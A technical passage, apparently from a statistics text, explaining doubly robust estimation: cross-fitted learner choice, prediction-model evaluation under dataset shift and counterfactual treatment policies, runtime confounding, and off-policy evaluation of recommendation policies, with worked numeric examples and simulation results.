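Xu, Ma and Xiang (2026), in *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Double Machine Learning*, compared intervals across learners in July 2026, but for a partially linear model instead of AIPW. Their estimator predicts both the outcome and the treatment from X, then regresses the outcome's residuals on the treatment's residuals. Let τ be the true effect, e_Y and e_T the errors of the two fitted functions, and v the variance of the treatment that X does not explain. With cross-fitting, the large-sample bias is

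(E[e_T e_Y] − τE[e_T²]) / (v + E[e_T²]).

The first term is a product of errors, as in AIPW. The second term grows with the size of the effect and remains even if the outcome model is perfect, so the estimator is not doubly robust.

The team used five-fold cross-fitting and 1,000 bootstrap resamples. They ran each design on 500 datasets, or 300 for the one with irrelevant features. The table gives coverage with 3,000 people, with the analytic interval first and the bootstrap interval second:

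| Design | Linear model | Random forest | Boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, effect 0.6 | 95% / 96% | 59% / 52% | 54% / 35% | 94% / 92% |
| Nonlinear, continuous treatment, effect 0.6 | 0% / 0% | 98% / 98% | 81% / 72% | 89% / 100% |
| Same, effect 5 | 0% / 0% | 75% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 91% |
| Nonlinear, yes-or-no treatment, effect 0.6 | 71% / 72% | 93% / 98% | 96% / 96% | 94% / 70% |
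| Same, effect 5 | 76% / 75% | 98% / 3% | 67% / 7% | 28% / 0% |
| 50 irrelevant features, effect 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 19% / 76% | 0% / 0% |

No learner was reliable in every design. The random forest did best in most nonlinear designs, but its intervals failed when the true relationship was linear or when most features were irrelevant. The best learner also varied by design in Ballinari and Bearth's simulations.

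A larger treatment effect increased the bias of boosting and neural networks, as the bias formula predicts. In the nonlinear design with a continuous treatment and 1,000 people, raising the treatment effect τ from 0.6 to 5 changed boosting's bias from −0.019 to −0.173. The linear model's bias stayed at 0.214 because the model's error in predicting the outcome is exactly τe_T plus a part that does not depend on τ, so the two terms containing τ in the bias formula cancel.

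Bootstrapping did not reliably improve intervals with poor coverage, and it sometimes made good coverage much worse. With a binary treatment and an effect of 5, the forest's analytic intervals covered the truth 98% of the time and its bootstrap intervals 3%. The two were almost equally wide, so the bootstrap intervals must have been centred in the wrong place, possibly because copies of the same person landed in different folds. Xu and colleagues do not describe keeping them together.

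They also estimated how rurality, measured on a nine-point scale, affects obesity in 2,999 American counties. The estimated increase in obesity per additional point was 0.06 percentage points with linear models, 0.09 with a forest and 0.36 with a neural network. The network's 95% interval, 0.30 to 0.42, does not overlap either of the other two intervals. An analyst who reported only one learner's interval would have understated the uncertainty.

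### Why the best predictor can give a worse estimate

Analysts usually choose a learner by the average squared prediction error of each model separately, but the bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the average product of the propensity and outcome models' errors, weighted by 1/π̂: E[(π̂ − π)(μ̂ − μ)/π̂].

Suppose the propensity model in the running example assigns a propensity of 0.5 to every prompt. One outcome model predicts 0.85 for easy prompts and 0.55 for hard ones, so it is off by 0.05 for both. Another predicts 1.0 and 0.6, so it is off by 0.10 for both.

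| Outcome model (easy, hard) | Typical error | Plug-in estimate | Correction | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.70 | +0.03 | 0.73 |
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 |

The outcome model with twice the error gives the correct estimate because its predictions are too high by the same amount on every prompt, and a constant error can be measured from the rated prompts regardless of their mix of easy and hard ones. The more accurate model's predictions are too low on easy prompts and too high on hard ones, and the propensity model's errors follow the same pattern.

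Prediction error also gives most weight to cases where errors matter less. An evaluator can measure the outcome model's error only on rated prompts, 80% of which are easy in the running example, but errors on hard prompts affect the estimate more because so few of those prompts have ratings. A propensity model can also predict R better by using features that only inflate the weights, such as time of arrival in the earlier example.

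Xu and colleagues tuned boosting and neural networks to minimise prediction error, but both were still badly biased in several designs. Even so, good prediction usually helps. TabPFN, which was designed for prediction, gave the most accurate estimates in most of Weckstein and colleagues' settings when used with cross-fitting.

Balance checks can mislead in a similar way. In the complex design, weights from logistic regression balanced the observed features Z₁ to Z₄ well between treated and untreated people but left the hidden variables C₁ to C₄ unbalanced. Across learners, bias was closely related to balance on the hidden variables, which an analyst could not have checked, and only weakly related to balance on the observed ones.

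### Choosing a super learner's library

If every candidate in a super learner misses a pattern, their weighted average generally misses it too. In the complex design, a library of generalized additive models without interactions would learn nothing about C₃, no matter how many models it contained or how well cross-validation chose among them.

The choice of library also affects the width of the super learner's intervals when the true functions are simple. The lightweight and default libraries both include ordinary regression, and cross-validation can give it most of the weight in the simple design. Intervals from these two libraries were only slightly wider there than intervals computed with the true functions. The flexible library does not include ordinary regression, and its intervals were about 10% wider than those computed with the true functions. In the complex design, however, the flexible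 library had the lowest bias of the three.

A sensible library for a moderate number of features therefore contains ordinary regression, additive curves, trees, and at least one candidate that can model interactions. Zivich and Breskin recommend including the same algorithm with several settings, because software defaults can be poor. When there are hundreds of features and few cases, as in Meng and Huang's data, penalised regression belongs in the library, and screening can remove features before the slower algorithms run. However, screening may drop a feature such as Z₃, which matters only in combination with another and may look irrelevant on its own.

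Larger libraries take longer to run. Zivich and Breskin repeated double cross-fitting 100 times, so a single estimate required 600 super learners and took over two hours on one processor. Cross-fitting is also more important with flexible candidates, as in the Melbourne study, where the full library had the worst coverage without it. When Weckstein and colleagues added TabPFN to the lightweight library, coverage improved with 200 people and no cross-fitting, but there was no meaningful difference with cross-fitting.

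### Selecting learners by the final estimate

Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Selective machine learning of doubly robust functionals*, choose learners by their effect on the estimate itself. They cannot measure the bias directly, because the true value is unknown. Instead, they turn Robins and colleagues' proposal, to look for a model whose estimates agree across all its pairings, into a selection rule:

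1. Fit every candidate propensity model and outcome model on one part of the data.
2. On the rest, compute the doubly robust estimate for every pair. Repeat with other splits and average the squared differences between estimates.
3. For each propensity model, find the largest squared difference that a change of outcome model produces. For each outcome model, find the largest that a change of propensity model produces.
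4. Choose the pair for which these two numbers have the smallest sum.

With a correct and a flat version of each model, the running example gives these estimates:

| | Flat propensity model | Correct propensity model |
|---|---|---|
| Flat outcome model | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Correct outcome model | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the flat propensity model, changing the outcome model moves the estimate by 0.12, a squared difference of 0.0144. With the flat outcome model, changing the propensity model moves it by the same amount. The squared differences sum to 0.0288 for the pair of flat models, 0.0144 for each mixed pair and 0 for the pair of correct models, so the rule picks the correct pair.

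In simulations with 1,000 people and 200 repetitions, intervals based on this rule had 95% coverage and an average width of 0.58. TMLE with a super learner had narrower intervals, at 0.36, but only 87% coverage. That comparison may be uneven, because Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe cross-fitting for the other estimators but not for TMLE. Cross-fitted Lasso also had 95% coverage, with a width of 0.47, so a valid interval did not require the selection rule here. The rule more clearly helped by protecting against a bad candidate. Boosting gave an extreme estimate in one sample of 500 people, which made its average bias about 99 times that of the selection rule.

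The rule can fail when all the candidates have the same error. If no candidate in the running example uses difficulty, every pair gives the same value, 0.82. As with a super learner, the analyst has to supply at least one good candidate.

The analyst can also test complete procedures on simulated data before looking at any estimate from the real data. Nance, Petersen and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing and fully specifying the estimator in advance, using simulations that reproduce the main difficulties of the application, such as strong confounding and missing outcomes. Meng and Huang built a tool for this that generates artificial treatments and outcomes from the user's dataset and reports how several estimators perform. An evaluator could similarly keep the real prompts, simulate scores and ratings with a known average, and compare the bias and coverage of each learner. The result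 depends on how realistic the simulated scores are, so the evaluator should try several versions, including some in which the scores depend on combinations of features.

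## Testing a prediction model for a new population or treatment policy

A prediction model can do well on its developers' test data but worse in use because the new patients differ or their doctors treat them differently. Doubly robust estimation can adjust a test result for either change. The score Y is then the tested model's loss on a case, which measures how wrong its prediction was, and θ is the average loss under the new conditions.

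Let g(X) be the tested model's predicted risk of disease for a patient, and let D equal 1 if the patient develops the disease and 0 otherwise. A common loss is the squared error, Y = (D − g(X))², whose average is the Brier score. The outcome model μ̂(X) then predicts the tested model's squared error for a patient.

The tested model can be badly wrong without invalidating its evaluation. Suppose it predicts a risk of 0.3 for patients whose true risk is 0.5. Its squared-error loss is 0.49 for the half who develop the disease and 0.09 for the rest, so the average is 0.29. The outcome model only has to estimate this average loss for these patients.

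For yes-or-no outcomes there is a shortcut. D² equals D, so the expected loss is

μ(X) = P(D = 1 | X)(1 − 2g(X)) + g(X)²,

and the analyst only needs to estimate the probability of disease. The shortcut fails if that estimate repeats the tested model's mistake. Inserting 0.3 instead of 0.5 gives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.09 = 0.21. This is the loss the tested model would have if its own probabilities were right, and it is too low.

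### A target population without outcomes

In the setting that Morrison and colleagues studied, the analyst has outcomes for a source sample but only patient characteristics for a sample from the target population. R equals 1 for source cases, and π(X) is the probability that a case in the combined data comes from the source. The method assumes covariate shift, which means that the two populations may contain different mixes of patients, but patients with the same X have the same risk in both. With n₀ target cases, the estimator is

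θ̂ = (1/n₀) Σ [ (1 − Rᵢ) μ̂(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ ((1 − π̂(Xᵢ))/π̂(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) ].

The first term averages the predicted losses over the target sample. The second term is the usual correction, weighted by the odds that a case with the same X comes from the target sample.

Suppose the tested model's average loss is 0.10 on younger patients and 0.25 on older ones. The source sample has 800 younger and 200 older patients, so the average loss there is 0.13. The target sample has 100 of each, so the average loss there is 0.175. The odds of being in the target sample rather than the source sample are 100/800 = 0.125 for younger patients and 100/200 = 0.5 for older ones. If the outcome model predicts a loss of 0.13 for everyone, its errors (actual minus predicted loss) sum to −24 for the younger source patients and 24 for the older ones. The correction is (−24 × 0.125 + 24 × 0.5)/200 = 0.045, which raises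 the estimate from 0.13 to 0.175.

The relative sizes of the two samples don't affect the answer. Doubling the source sample halves each source case's odds of belonging to the target sample, and therefore its weight, but there are twice as many cases. The bias is the same product of errors as before, E[(π̂ − π)(μ̂ − μ)/π̂], divided by the target's share of the combined sample. When the source sample is much larger than the target sample, most propensities are close to 1, where small errors matter because raising an estimate from 0.98 to 0.99 cuts the weight by about half.

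Morrison and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people each. The chances of being in the source sample and of having the outcome both depended on three variables and their squares. The tested model was a logistic regression that deliberately omitted the squares. Its average loss was 12% lower in the source sample than in the target population. In this design, people with extreme values are more likely to be in the source sample and very likely to have the outcome, so a model fitted to the source makes larger errors on everyone else. The doubly robust estimate was biased only when both nuisance models omitted the squares. With generalized additive models for both, its bias was 1.1%.

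They then returned to the lung cancer model, using 25,825 people from one arm of the screening trial as the source sample and 189 eligible people from the national survey as the target sample. The people surveyed represent different numbers of Americans, so the estimator also used the survey's weights. They computed standard errors with a bootstrap that followed the survey's sampling design.

| Estimator | Brier score in the target population | Standard error |
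|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Plug-in | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the average loss in the trial data. The doubly robust estimate had an approximate 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.062.

The plug-in estimate adds little independent support because the tested model and the outcome model may share errors. Both were logistic regressions without squared or interaction terms, fitted to different halves of the trial data. The weighting estimate uses the observed losses and no outcome model, so its agreement with the others is more informative.

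The Brier score can be higher in the target population even if the model distinguishes patients who develop the disease from those who don't equally well there, because the score for a rare disease depends mostly on how common the disease is. If 5% of people develop it, predicting 5% for everyone gives a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If 8% develop it, predicting 8% for everyone gives 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736.

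### When some target outcomes are available

An analyst who has outcomes for a few target cases can average the losses on those cases alone. This needs no nuisance models, but it is imprecise. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, show how to add the source data. Let T equal 1 for target cases, and let q(X) be the probability that a case with those characteristics comes from the target. Under covariate shift, the estimator is

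θ̂ = (1/n₀) Σ [ Tᵢ μ̂(Xᵢ) + q̂(Xᵢ)(Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) ].

Every case now has a score. The weights q̂(X) cannot exceed 1, whereas the odds weights used when the target has no outcomes have no upper limit.

The precision gained from the source data depends on the model being tested. Suppose 10% of the cases at every value of X come from the target. Adding the source data then reduces the estimate's variance, relative to the target-only average, by 90% of the share of the loss's variance that X does not explain. If X explains half of the loss's variance, the reduction is 45%. A good model's errors are mostly noise that X cannot predict, so the source data help most when evaluating good models.

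Extra cases without scores, by contrast, reduce the variance by 90% of the share that X explains, provided they have the same mix of X as the target. They therefore help most with a poor model, whose mistakes are predictable from X.

Target outcomes also allow a partial test of the covariate shift assumption. The analyst subtracts the target-only average from the doubly robust estimate and divides the difference by √(SE₁² − SE₂²), where SE₁ is the standard error of the target-only average and SE₂ that of the doubly robust estimate. If the target-only average is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.020, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.012, the result is −0.04/0.016 = −2.5. Chance alone seldom produces a gap that large. A small gap is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because the assumption can fail without changing the average loss.

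Qiu and colleagues also prove that if an estimator stays centred on θ with a valid normal approximation, however wrong both nuisance models are, it cannot be more precise in large samples than the target-only average. The extra precision depends on estimating the nuisance models well.

### Performance if a treatment were withheld

A change of treatment policy creates missing outcomes within a single population. Doctors deciding whether to prescribe statins want to know a patient's risk without them, but many patients in the available data took statins. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, estimate how well a model would have predicted if nobody had received the treatment. R equals 1 for untreated people, whose outcomes without treatment are observed, and π(X) is the probability of being untreated. The estimator is the standard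 AIPW formula, applied to the test set with the squared error (D − g(X))² as the score. The two usual assumptions still apply, so X must include everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome. The tested model can use fewer variables than the nuisance models.

Ignoring treatment when comparing models can lead an analyst to choose the worse one. In one simulation, treatment lowered a continuous outcome by 3 units, and about half the people received it. One regression ignored treatment, and another used weights to predict outcomes without treatment. On the observed test data, the first had a mean squared error of 2.9 and the second 5.5. If nobody had received treatment, the errors would have been 3.6 and 1.0. A weighting estimator recovered both of these untreated-population errors.

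The second simulation tested the doubly robust estimator when the nuisance models were wrong. Boyer and colleagues generated 10,000 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome and 500 people in each test set. The true Brier score without treatment was 0.211, and the unadjusted estimate was 2.1% too low. The wrong nuisance models were logistic regressions that left out squared terms. Spread is the standard deviation of the estimates multiplied by the square root of the test-set size:

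| Nuisance models | Plug-in: bias | Spread | Weighting: bias | Spread | Doubly robust: bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.2% | 0.333 | 0.2% | 0.517 | 0.0% | 0.454 |
| Propensity model wrong | 0.2% | 0.333 | 4.7% | 0.358 | 0.2% | 0.349 |
| Outcome model wrong | 2.9% | 0.356 | 0.2% | 0.517 | 0.0% | 0.625 |
| Both additive models | 0.8% | 0.348 | 1.1% | 0.422 | 0.1% | 0.403 |

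The doubly robust estimate stayed almost unbiased when either model was wrong, but a wrong outcome model raised its spread from 0.454 to 0.625. With 500 test cases, the standard deviation rises from 0.020 to 0.028, and an analyst would need about 90% more cases to offset the increase. The estimate was also less precise than weighting alone, which uses no outcome model.

With 500 test cases, a bias of 4.7% is 0.88 standard deviations of the weighting estimate, so a nominal 95% interval of the right width would cover the true Brier score about 86% of the time. With 5,000 test cases, coverage would fall to about 20%.

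### The statin study

Boyer and colleagues applied the method to a cohort study of heart disease in six American communities. Of its participants, 4,149 met the criteria for the analysis, and 288 of these had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event during follow-up. The analysis compared an ordinary logistic model with one weighted to predict risk without statins. Both nuisance models were logistic regressions without squares or interactions. Standard errors are in parentheses:

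| Estimator | Brier score: ordinary model | Brier score: weighted model | AUC: ordinary model | AUC: weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.069 (0.003) | 0.072 (0.003) | 0.710 (0.013) | 0.708 (0.014) |
| Plug-in | 0.086 (0.005) | 0.085 (0.004) | 0.719 (0.015) | 0.727 (0.015) |
| Weighting | 0.109 (0.013) | 0.099 (0.009) | 0.753 (0.025) | 0.778 (0.029) |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 (0.006) | 0.087 (0.005) | 0.740 (0.023) | 0.751 (0.023) |

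Boyer and colleagues conclude from the gaps between the three adjusted estimates that at least one nuisance model may be wrong.

The Brier scores suggest that the propensity model may be wrong. For the ordinary model, the doubly robust estimate is within 0.004 of the plug-in estimate but 0.019 below the weighting estimate. The 0.019 gap means that the total predicted loss of the weighted untreated patients is too high, because the weights add up to too much, are too large for patients with high predicted losses, or both. The gap could also be due to chance, since the weighting estimate has a large standard error and the study gives no standard errors for the gaps. If the propensity model is wrong, the doubly robust estimate depends on the outcome model, which may be wrong too.

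Boyer and colleagues write that the adjusted AUCs were lower than the unadjusted ones, but their figures show the adjusted AUCs were higher. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so these results do not suggest that the models would rank patients worse without statins. The higher Brier scores may partly reflect the extra heart attacks and strokes that would occur without treatment.

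The unadjusted Brier score is better for the ordinary model, while all three adjusted scores are better for the weighted one. The doubly robust scores differ by only 0.003, which is less than either model's standard error. Those standard errors aren't enough to judge the difference, because both models' losses come from the same patients and tend to rise and fall together. Qiu and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two models' losses as Y, which gives a standard error for the difference.

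### Measures that compare pairs of people

The AUC of a disease model compares predicted risks within pairs of people, one who develops the disease and one who does not. It has no value for a single person, so it cannot serve as Y in the estimators above. Some people's outcomes are also missing, so it is unknown which group they belong to.

Boyer and colleagues therefore write the AUC as a ratio of two sums over pairs. Let p̂ᵢ be the estimated probability that person i would develop the disease without treatment. The plug-in version is

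AUC = Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ⱼ) 1[gᵢ > gⱼ] / Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ⱼ),

where 1[gᵢ > gⱼ] equals 1 if the tested model gives person i the higher risk and 0 otherwise. Each pair counts in proportion to the probability that i develops the disease and j does not. The weighting version uses only pairs of untreated people in which i did develop the disease and j did not, and gives each pair a weight of 1/(π̂ᵢπ̂ⱼ). If one person represents two similar people and the other represents five, their pair represents ten.

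The study reports doubly robust AUCs but leaves the derivation of such an estimator to future work. One construction replaces p̂ᵢ in both sums with the person's doubly robust contribution,

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ + (Rᵢ/π̂ᵢ)(Dᵢ − p̂ᵢ).

If the nuisance models are fitted on separate data and either one is correct, ĉᵢ averages to the true risk among people with the same X. Different people are independent, so ĉᵢ(1 − ĉⱼ) averages to the true probability that i develops the disease and j does not. Both sums are therefore right on average, and their ratio approaches the true AUC. Each person appears in many pairs, so the usual standard error for an average does not apply, but a bootstrap that resamples people can replace it.

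In the second simulation, the true AUC was 0.784 and the unadjusted estimate was 5.4% too low. The doubly robust estimates were within 0.3% of the truth when either nuisance model was wrong. A wrong outcome model again increased the spread, from 1.192 to 1.317.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, developed similar measures for outcomes that take time to occur, such as death while waiting for a liver transplant. They stop following a person who departs from the treatment strategy of interest and weight those who remain by the inverse of their probability of remaining. Their version of the c-index, a relative of the AUC, measures how often, in a pair of people, the one with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. Each pair is weighted by the product of the two people's weights.

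The weights grow quickly over repeated visits. Someone with a 0.9 chance of staying on the strategy at each of ten visits has a final weight of 2.9, and someone with a 0.7 chance has a weight of 35. These estimators use weighting alone, so they have no outcome model to correct for wrong weights. The simpler method, testing predictions only on people who followed the strategy, causes selection bias because those people may differ from the rest.

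### Information that is unavailable when people use the model

A model in use may lack some of the information that influenced past decisions. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) call this runtime confounding in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. Their example is a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which allegations to investigate. The workers hear the call, but the risk model has only administrative records, partly because existing software cannot process calls in real time. The developers also exclude race from the model.

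Suppose that, among families with identical records, half the calls are alarming. Workers investigate 80% of the alarming calls and 20% of the others. An investigation would lead to an offer of services for 60% of the alarming calls and 20% of the others. If workers investigated every call, 40% of these families would receive an offer. Among the families they do investigate, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% receive one. A model trained on investigated families would therefore predict 0.52, and a test on investigated families would wrongly rate that prediction as more accurate than 0.40.

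The remedy is to include the call in the nuisance models, even though the tested model cannot use it. Coston and colleagues fit both nuisance models with all the recorded information and estimate the tested model's mean squared error by AIPW with two-fold cross-fitting.

They also used doubly robust contributions to train a model. They computed one for each family from all the information, with the outcome itself as the score, and then fitted the final model to these values using only the permitted features. On more than 30,000 calls, the estimated errors were:

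| How the model was trained | Mean squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| On investigated families only | 0.290 | 0.287 to 0.293 |
| On plug-in predictions | 0.249 | 0.246 to 0.251 |
| On doubly robust contributions | 0.248 | 0.245 to 0.250 |

Both corrected methods clearly improved on the standard one, but the data do not show which of the two is better. These intervals are valid only if the records include everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the outcome.

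*Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to prediction intervals for individuals. A 90% prediction interval should contain the outcomes of 90% of people in the target population, whereas a confidence interval concerns an average. In its simplest form, the method estimates a margin r such that 90% of people in the target population would have a prediction error of at most r. That share is the average of a variable Y that equals 1 if a person's error is at most r and 0 otherwise, so doubly robust estimation applies.

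The method weights each source case by the inverse probability of its treatment, given everything recorded in the source, times the odds of belonging to the target, given only the features available in the target. A treatment probability of 0.25 and odds of 0.5 give a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The treatment model and the target-membership model are each paired with an outcome model, and the error in coverage depends on two products of nuisance errors, one for each pair.

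In simulations, intervals that ignored runtime confounding missed the 90% coverage target at every sample size. Coverage settled close to 90% for both the doubly robust intervals and those based on weighting alone, but the weighting intervals were sometimes wider. On 1,000 datasets modelled on a real trial, the doubly robust method had a slight bias in coverage, while weighting performed well. Barnatchez and colleagues suspect that the outcome models were hard to learn in those data.

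### Evidence on flexible nuisance learners

Morrison et al. and Boyer et al. tested only logistic regressions and generalized additive models as nuisance learners. In the simulations with additive models, the true log-odds were sums of separate effects of each variable, which is the form an additive model can fit. Their results therefore provide little evidence about data with interactions.

Qiu and colleagues used super learners with a library of linear models, Lasso, additive models and boosting. In one simulation, the total sample size was 500, 1,000 or 2,000, and 10% of the cases had usable outcomes, chosen without regard to X. The estimates centred on the true loss even when the outcome model was deliberately poor. In some scenarios, the team made it poor by removing boosting, the only learner in the library that could capture interactions. With the full library and at least 1,000 cases,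 the estimates were much less variable than the plain average when the tested model was poor. But this simulation was the easiest case, because a wrong outcome model cannot cause bias when every case has the same chance of having a usable outcome. The results of a second simulation, in which selection depended on X, also agreed with their theory.

Coston and colleagues used random forests to build the hotline model. In their simulation with 500 variables, most of them irrelevant, models built with forests had much higher errors than models built with Lasso. None of these studies compares forests with other nuisance learners for estimating a tested model's loss, so the best available guide is research on treatment effects.

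That guide is imperfect because losses are unusually distributed, with many small values and a few large ones. If 5% of people develop a disease and the tested model predicts 5% for everyone, the loss is 0.0025 for 95 people in 100 and 0.9025 for the other five. A learner trained directly on 1,000 such losses has only about 50 large ones to learn from.

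## Evaluating decision policies from logged data

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy's decisions to estimate how well a new policy would perform. In the earlier example, a streaming platform wants to judge a new recommendation system from its existing logs.

The simplest version is the contextual bandit. On each visit, the platform observes a context X (the user and the occasion), takes an action A, and receives a reward Y for that action. Its choice does not affect later visits. Let π(a | X) be the probability that the old policy, or logging policy, takes action a, and let ν(a | X) be the same probability for the new policy, or target policy. The outcome model now predicts the reward of each action, μ̂(X, a), so researchers in this field call it a reward model. The doubly robust estimator is

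θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ ν(a | Xᵢ) μ̂(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ],

where wᵢ = ν(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)/π̂(Aᵢ | Xᵢ). The inner sum is the reward that the model predicts under the new policy, and the rest is the usual correction. If the new policy always takes one particular action in each context, this is the AIPW formula with R = 1 when the logged action matches it.

Suppose the platform recommends either a film or a series. The old policy picks the film with probability 0.8, and the new policy picks it with probability 0.2. Users play 30% of recommended films and 50% of recommended series, so the new policy's value is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46, compared with 0.34 for the old one. A log of 1,000 visits would contain these counts on average:

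| Action | Visits | Plays | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 800 | 240 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
| Series | 200 | 100 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 |

A reward model that predicts 0.4 for both actions gives a plug-in estimate of 0.40. Its errors sum to 240 − 320 = −80 on films and 100 − 80 = 20 on series. The correction is (−80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/1,000 = 0.06, which brings the estimate to 0.46.

### When the platform records its probabilities

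In most of the earlier examples, the analyst had to estimate the propensities. A platform that chooses its own actions at random can record the probability of each choice, and a poor reward model then adds variance but no bias. The table shows how much this matters in the film and series example with 1,000 visits:

| Predicted reward (film, series) | Plug-in estimate | Average doubly robust estimate | Standard error |
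|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5 (correct) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.029 |
| 0, 0 (the weighting estimator) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.037 |
| 0, 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.039 |

The worst model in the table makes the estimate slightly less precise than having no model at all.

In their longer paper on policy evaluation, Dudík and colleagues allow the logging policy to learn from earlier visits and change over time. The estimated probability for each visit may then depend only on earlier visits. They also warn that engineering constraints in web search and advertising mean the probabilities are rarely known perfectly. For example, if another program replaces some of the chosen items before users see them, the recorded probabilities are wrong. If a platform wrongly believed that it had recommended films and series equally often, the weights would be 0.4 and 1.6. The correction with the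 flat reward model would then be zero, and the estimate would stay at 0.40.

### Where the variance comes from

Dudík and colleagues derived the variance as well as the bias formula given earlier. For a new policy that takes one particular action in each context, write Δ = μ̂ − μ for the reward model's error on that action and δ = 1 − π/π̂ for the propensity error. Then

n × Var(θ̂) = E[πσ²/π̂²] + Var(μ + δΔ) + E[π(1 − π)Δ²/π̂²].

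The first term is noise in the rewards, and the second is chance variation in the mix of contexts. The third comes from whether the old policy happened to take the new policy's action. With recorded probabilities, the third term simplifies to E[Δ²(1 − π)/π]. The weighting estimator has the same term with μ² in place of Δ², so a reward model helps when its errors are smaller than the expected rewards. If the old policy chose evenly among ten actions, (1 − π)/π is 9. An expected reward of 0.5 then adds 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the variance for weighting, while a reward model that is off by 0.2 adds 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. The plug-in estimator has neither the first term nor the third, so its variance is usually the lowest.

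To test the theory, Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into bandit problems. The policy to be evaluated was a classifier, its actions were the possible labels, and the log revealed whether one randomly chosen label was right for each case. They knew every logging probability and used a linear reward model. These are root mean squared errors in the estimated error rate, over 500 random logs:

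| Dataset | Labels | Cases | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 6 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Ecoli | 8 | 336 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Yeast | 10 | 1,484 | 0.193 | 0.099 | 0.076 |
| Pendigits | 10 | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 26 | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

The plug-in's error was entirely bias, and more data would not have reduced it. The doubly robust estimator beat weighting on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on Pendigits.

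The gain was smaller on real web traffic. The team had records of 3.9 million users of an internet portal, who made an average of 23.8 visits each, and sampled users with known probabilities that depended on each user's features. Averaged across sample sizes, the root mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate of mean visits was 13.6% lower than that of the weighting estimate. The improvement came from lower variance, as the theory predicts when the probabilities are known.

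### Sequences of decisions

Many policies make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. For example, a doctor changes a treatment after seeing how the patient responds, and a chatbot's reply influences what the user writes next. Jiang and Li (2016) extended the doubly robust estimator to such sequences in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

Let Sₜ be the situation at step t. The model q̂(Sₜ, a) predicts the total reward from step t onwards if the next action is a and the new policy makes all later decisions. Its average over the new policy's choices is v̂(Sₜ). For a sequence of H steps, set D at step H + 1 to zero and work backwards:

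Dₜ = v̂(Sₜ) + ρₜ (Yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − q̂(Sₜ, Aₜ)), where ρₜ = ν(Aₜ | Sₜ)/π(Aₜ | Sₜ).

Each step is a bandit problem in which the reward is Yₜ plus the estimate for the rest of the sequence. The final estimate is the average of D₁ over all logged sequences. (If later rewards count for less, a discount factor multiplies Dₜ₊₁.)

Suppose a user visits twice and the model predicts 0.4 plays per visit. The old policy recommended a series both times, and the user played only the first. At the second visit, D₂ = 0.4 + 4 × (0 − 0.4) = −1.2. At the first, D₁ = 0.8 + 4 × (1 − 1.2 − 0.8) = −3.2, while the true value is 0.92 plays. The average over many users is still right, but D₁ multiplies the error at the second visit by 4 × 4 = 16.

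These ratios keep multiplying as sequences get longer. The product ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ always averages 1, but its average square grows exponentially. In the film and series example, one step gives 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 = 3.25, and t steps give 3.25ᵗ. The table also shows a new policy that picks the film with probability 0.7, close to the old policy's 0.8:

| Steps | Average squared product, film probability 0.2 | Film probability 0.7 |
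|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 363 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 131,000 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 17 billion | 3.36 |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of sequences divided by this figure. For the first policy, a million ten-step sequences give an effective sample size of about eight.

Even a perfect q̂ removes only the variance that comes from the old policy's random choices. The variance from noise in rewards and in what happens next remains, multiplied by the squared ratios. With a perfect model and 1,000 sequences of ten visits, the standard error in the example is 6.9 plays, which is larger than the 4.6 plays being estimated. Jiang and Li proved, for a simplified setting with a reward only at the end, that no unbiased estimator can do better if the whole history may affect what happens next. More precision requires an assumption, such as that one visit never affects the next. If that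 were known to be true, the analyst could treat the ten visits as separate decisions, and the standard error would fall to 0.09 plays.

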